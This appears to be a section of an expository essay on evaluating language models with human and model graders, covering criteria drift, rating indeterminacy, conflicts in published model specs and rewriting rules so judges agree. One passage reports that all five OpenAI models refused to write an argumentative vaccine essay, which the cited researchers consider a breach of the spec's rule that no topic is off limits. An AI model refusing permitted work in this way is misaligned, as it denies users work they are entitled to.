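A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), separated the criteria people write before seeing any output from those they write afterwards. The researchers interviewed experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading the outputs. Five language models also wrote criteria for the same tasks.

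Experts wrote criteria about facts and tried to prevent misconceptions, lay users cared more about usability and presentation, and the models wrote procedural checks on whether an output met the immediate requirements of the task. After seeing outputs, all three changed their criteria, and the new criteria were more alike because they referred to features of the outputs.

This convergence has two possible explanations. Reading an output may remind people of something that matters for any answer. A dietitian who sees a meal plan without portion sizes might add a criterion that plans must include them. But people may also turn an accidental feature into a requirement. If the plan lists three meals and two snacks, a grader might come to expect that layout and fail an equally good plan without it. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria may overfit to flawed responses, especially if developers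 rely on models alone to write them. In their study, experts and lay users reacted to errors and gaps in the outputs, but the models didn't.

A randomised experiment could test whether reading outputs mostly teaches graders what matters or whether graders mostly fit their criteria to the outputs they saw. Half of the graders would see outputs from one model and half from another. Both groups would then write criteria and apply them to outputs from a third model. If the first explanation is right, the two groups should pass and fail similar outputs. If the second is right, the results should depend on which model the graders saw first.

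### What a forced choice leaves out

Even a grader with settled standards may find more than one rating of an item defensible under the instructions, a condition called rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects which model to choose as a grader.

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which each rater picks one option. Researchers then usually combine the ratings into a gold label by majority vote, and they prefer the model grader that matches the most gold labels. The alternative is a response set, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

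For example, suppose ten people rate whether a reply is helpful. When they have to choose, six say yes and four say no, but seven of the ten would accept either answer. The other three would accept only one answer, and the forced choice doesn't reveal which. Four situations produce the same 6–4 split:

| Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept either and chose yes | Accept either and chose no | Total who accept yes | Total who accept no |
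|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

The gold label is "yes" in every row, so a model grader that answers "no" gets no credit. Yet at least seven of the ten raters would accept "no", and in the last two rows more raters would accept "no" than "yes".

Keeping the 60–40 split instead of the majority label preserves more information, but it doesn't solve this problem. If we ignore careless ratings,

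share choosing yes = share accepting only yes + (share accepting both × chance that they pick yes)

The ratings show only the 60% figure, which many combinations of underlying judgments could produce. The same split could also come from ten people who really disagree, each accepting only one answer.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. They had eight commercial models grade each item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a response-set prompt. Then they picked the best grader by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how many outputs have a given property.

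The first version of the paper reports that, when five models rated toxicity, the usual methods could select a grader that performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for indeterminacy. The later version, with the 11 tasks, puts the worst case at about 30%. In some tasks, the usual method picked the best grader. For ratings of fluency, choosing by one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and increased the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs by 28 percentage points.

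The rankings go wrong because graders who agree that two answers are acceptable can still differ in which one they choose. On the fluency task, model graders that had picked the negative rating would also accept the positive one about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. A grader can also match the gold labels while disagreeing with people about what is acceptable.

The best measure in the experiment compared the share of human raters who would accept each option with the share of the grader's runs that accepted it. It worked almost as well when the researchers estimated the human shares from forced-choice ratings and a sample of 100 items with both kinds of rating. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing full distributions of ratings instead of majority labels if only forced-choice ratings are available.

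The human data in this experiment were partly simulated. The existing datasets contain only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of values for how often people who chose one option would also accept the other. They based the range on the model graders and used the same value for every item in a task. They also defined success on the two practical jobs in terms of response sets, which favours measures that use them. The experiment is good evidence that forced-choice agreement can mislead, but the size of the effect with real raters is still uncertain.

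### Written rules that graders read differently

Some AI companies publish written rules for how their models should behave, and graders can use these rules to decide whether an answer is correct. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for places where these rules conflict or give too little guidance. They used language models to write over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as one for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson.

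Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude Opus 4 then scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of the 12 scores for the value on which they varied more. A standard deviation of 1.5 or more counted as high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

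To connect disagreement with the rules, the researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three models acted as judges. An answer failed if at least two of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind:

| Requests | All five models pass | Some pass and some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
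| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret a failure by all five models as a sign of a problem in the rules. If the answers vary widely and all break a rule, it may be impossible to follow every rule. In some cases, helping a user violated safety restrictions, but refusing violated the instruction to assume good intentions. If very different answers all pass, the rules may not specify which is better. In one such case, every model refused to explain how to build a weapon, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

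Both patterns occur, but the middle column is much larger. On 77% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed, the judges accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one other. As the judges read them, the rules separated good answers from bad ones on those requests, so the disagreement may only mean that some models followed the rules less well. Each model also answered each request only once, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary variation between runs.

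The judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa for the three judges was 0.42. o3 was also one of the five models under test. One dispute concerned a homeschooling plan that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 rated the plan compliant on the grounds that it contained no false statements, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it inaccurate on the grounds that it left out established theories.

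The failure rate depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' votes. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. The estimated number of faulty rules therefore depends on the same kind of aggregation that produces a gold label.

### Rewriting the rule to get agreement

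He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether clearer wording makes graders agree. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of conversations. Five judges would disagree this often if each had an independent 13% chance of dissenting.

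Some of the ambiguity may come from adapting the rules. Anthropic wrote the original rules for comparing two answers, for example by choosing the one that most supports freedom and equality. He et al. rewrote them as requirements for a single answer, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom". A pancake recipe doesn't mention freedom, so a judge has to decide whether it breaks the rule.

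The researchers then took five rules that were especially open to interpretation. They told a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, to read each rule in 12 different ways modelled on how lawyers interpret statutes. One reading followed the text narrowly, for instance, and another followed its broad purpose. A smaller model rewrote the rules to reduce the disagreement among the 12 readings. He and colleagues tested the revisions on 5,000 new conversations and measured disagreement by entropy, as in the earlier comparison of repeated answers:

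| Original requirement (shortened) | Revised requirement (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
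| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 readings differed from the other 11 in every conversation, the average entropy would be 0.414 bits, almost exactly the fourth rule's average before the change. Its average after the change corresponds to one differing reading in about 8% of conversations.

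He and colleagues had seven people compare the old and new wordings, and selected revisions that most of the seven thought had not substantially changed the meaning. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. The pancake recipe arguably breaks the original rule on torture, because it contains no opposition to torture, but it clearly satisfies the new one. Most ordinary conversations would be just as easy to judge under the new rule, which probably explains much of the agreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that the revision slightly changed this rule's meaning, although their discussion swaps the old and new versions.

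The readings can agree and still lead to wrong decisions, just as model graders can be consistent and wrong. He and colleagues concede that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

### Whether unstable output means an unclear rule

An ambiguous rule is one possible reason that a model keeps changing its decision about a case. If the case fits two readings of the rule about equally well, the model may have only a small margin between decisions. But a model may also be unstable on cases that everyone else finds clear, and some cases are borderline under any rule.

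Models can agree on an answer even when the rules seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers think this violated the Model Spec's instruction that no topic is off limits, although refusing fit its requirements on factual accuracy.

To find the source of the instability, a researcher could clarify the rule and run the same cases again:

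1. The rule's author decides a set of test cases in advance and keeps the decisions hidden.
2. Several models judge every case ten times each, and several informed people judge every case twice, some weeks apart.
3. The author writes a clearer version of the rule without looking at the test cases. Someone else writes a control version of similar length that changes the wording but clarifies nothing.
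4. The models and people judge the cases again under both new versions.

The control version is necessary because rewording alone can change a model's answers. Suppose that the models' judgments differ this often:

| Version of the rule | Two runs of the same model disagree | Runs of two different models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 30% |
| Control rewording | 12% | 29% |
| Clarified | 11% | 14% |

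In this invented example, the unclear rule caused most of the disagreement between models. Clarifying it cut the gap between the two columns from 18 points to 3. It had almost no effect on the changes from run to run, so those probably come from the models or the cases. If clarifying the rule had also lowered the first column, that would have meant the ambiguity was causing flips within each model.

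The human judgments help explain any remaining instability. If people agree with each other on the cases where a model changes its answer, the instability probably comes from the model. If each person gives the same judgment twice but people differ from one another, they probably disagree on principle or still read the clarified rule differently. If people change their own judgments, the cases may be borderline or lack necessary information. The researcher would also compare all the judgments with the author's hidden decisions to check whether the clearer rule had produced consistent mistakes.

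The rewriting experiment by He and colleagues comes close to this test. They measured how much room the wording leaves for interpretation by prompting one model to adopt 12 readings, but not how often the model changes its judgment when nobody tells it which reading to use. They also selected the revisions for agreement instead of letting an author say what the rule meant.

### What the remedies cost

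When a task has no single correct answer, evaluators can change the scoring or give graders more guidance:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept several answers | Ratings where more than one option is reasonable | Raters have to consider every option, and guessing becomes easier |
| Keep the distribution of ratings | Disagreement that a majority label would hide | Each item needs many raters |
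| Add worked examples to the rule | Ambiguous wording | Someone has to decide each example and keep the set up to date |
| Let graders abstain or answer "maybe" | Borderline cases and missing knowledge | Someone else has to handle the undecided cases |

Accepting more answers makes a test easier. On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time if one answer counts and 50% if two do. Evaluators can correct for this, but they need more questions to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

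Estimating the distribution of raters' answers to an item takes many raters because small groups give imprecise shares. If 60% of all possible raters would say yes, the share who say yes in a random group of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 100 raters, it falls to about 5 points. Datasets with three ratings per item, the minimum in the study by Guerdan and colleagues, provide little information about the distribution for any one item.

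Worked examples can be more precise than a general rule, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding them where judges disagree. But examples can conflict too, and a model may copy their accidental features. The boundary maps showed that even the order of examples can change a model's answers.

A "maybe" option is easy to add, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend it as long as raters are told exactly when to use it. In the example with ten raters, the seven who would accept either answer would choose "maybe", and nobody would mistake the result for a 6–4 disagreement. If the instructions were vague, some raters would use "maybe" for any case they found difficult, and the results would be ambiguous again.

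None of these remedies makes the model more stable. If scorers accept both "yes" and "no", a model that alternates between them has an error rate of zero, but two customers with the same question can still get opposite answers. Evaluators who accept several answers therefore need to report the flip rate separately.
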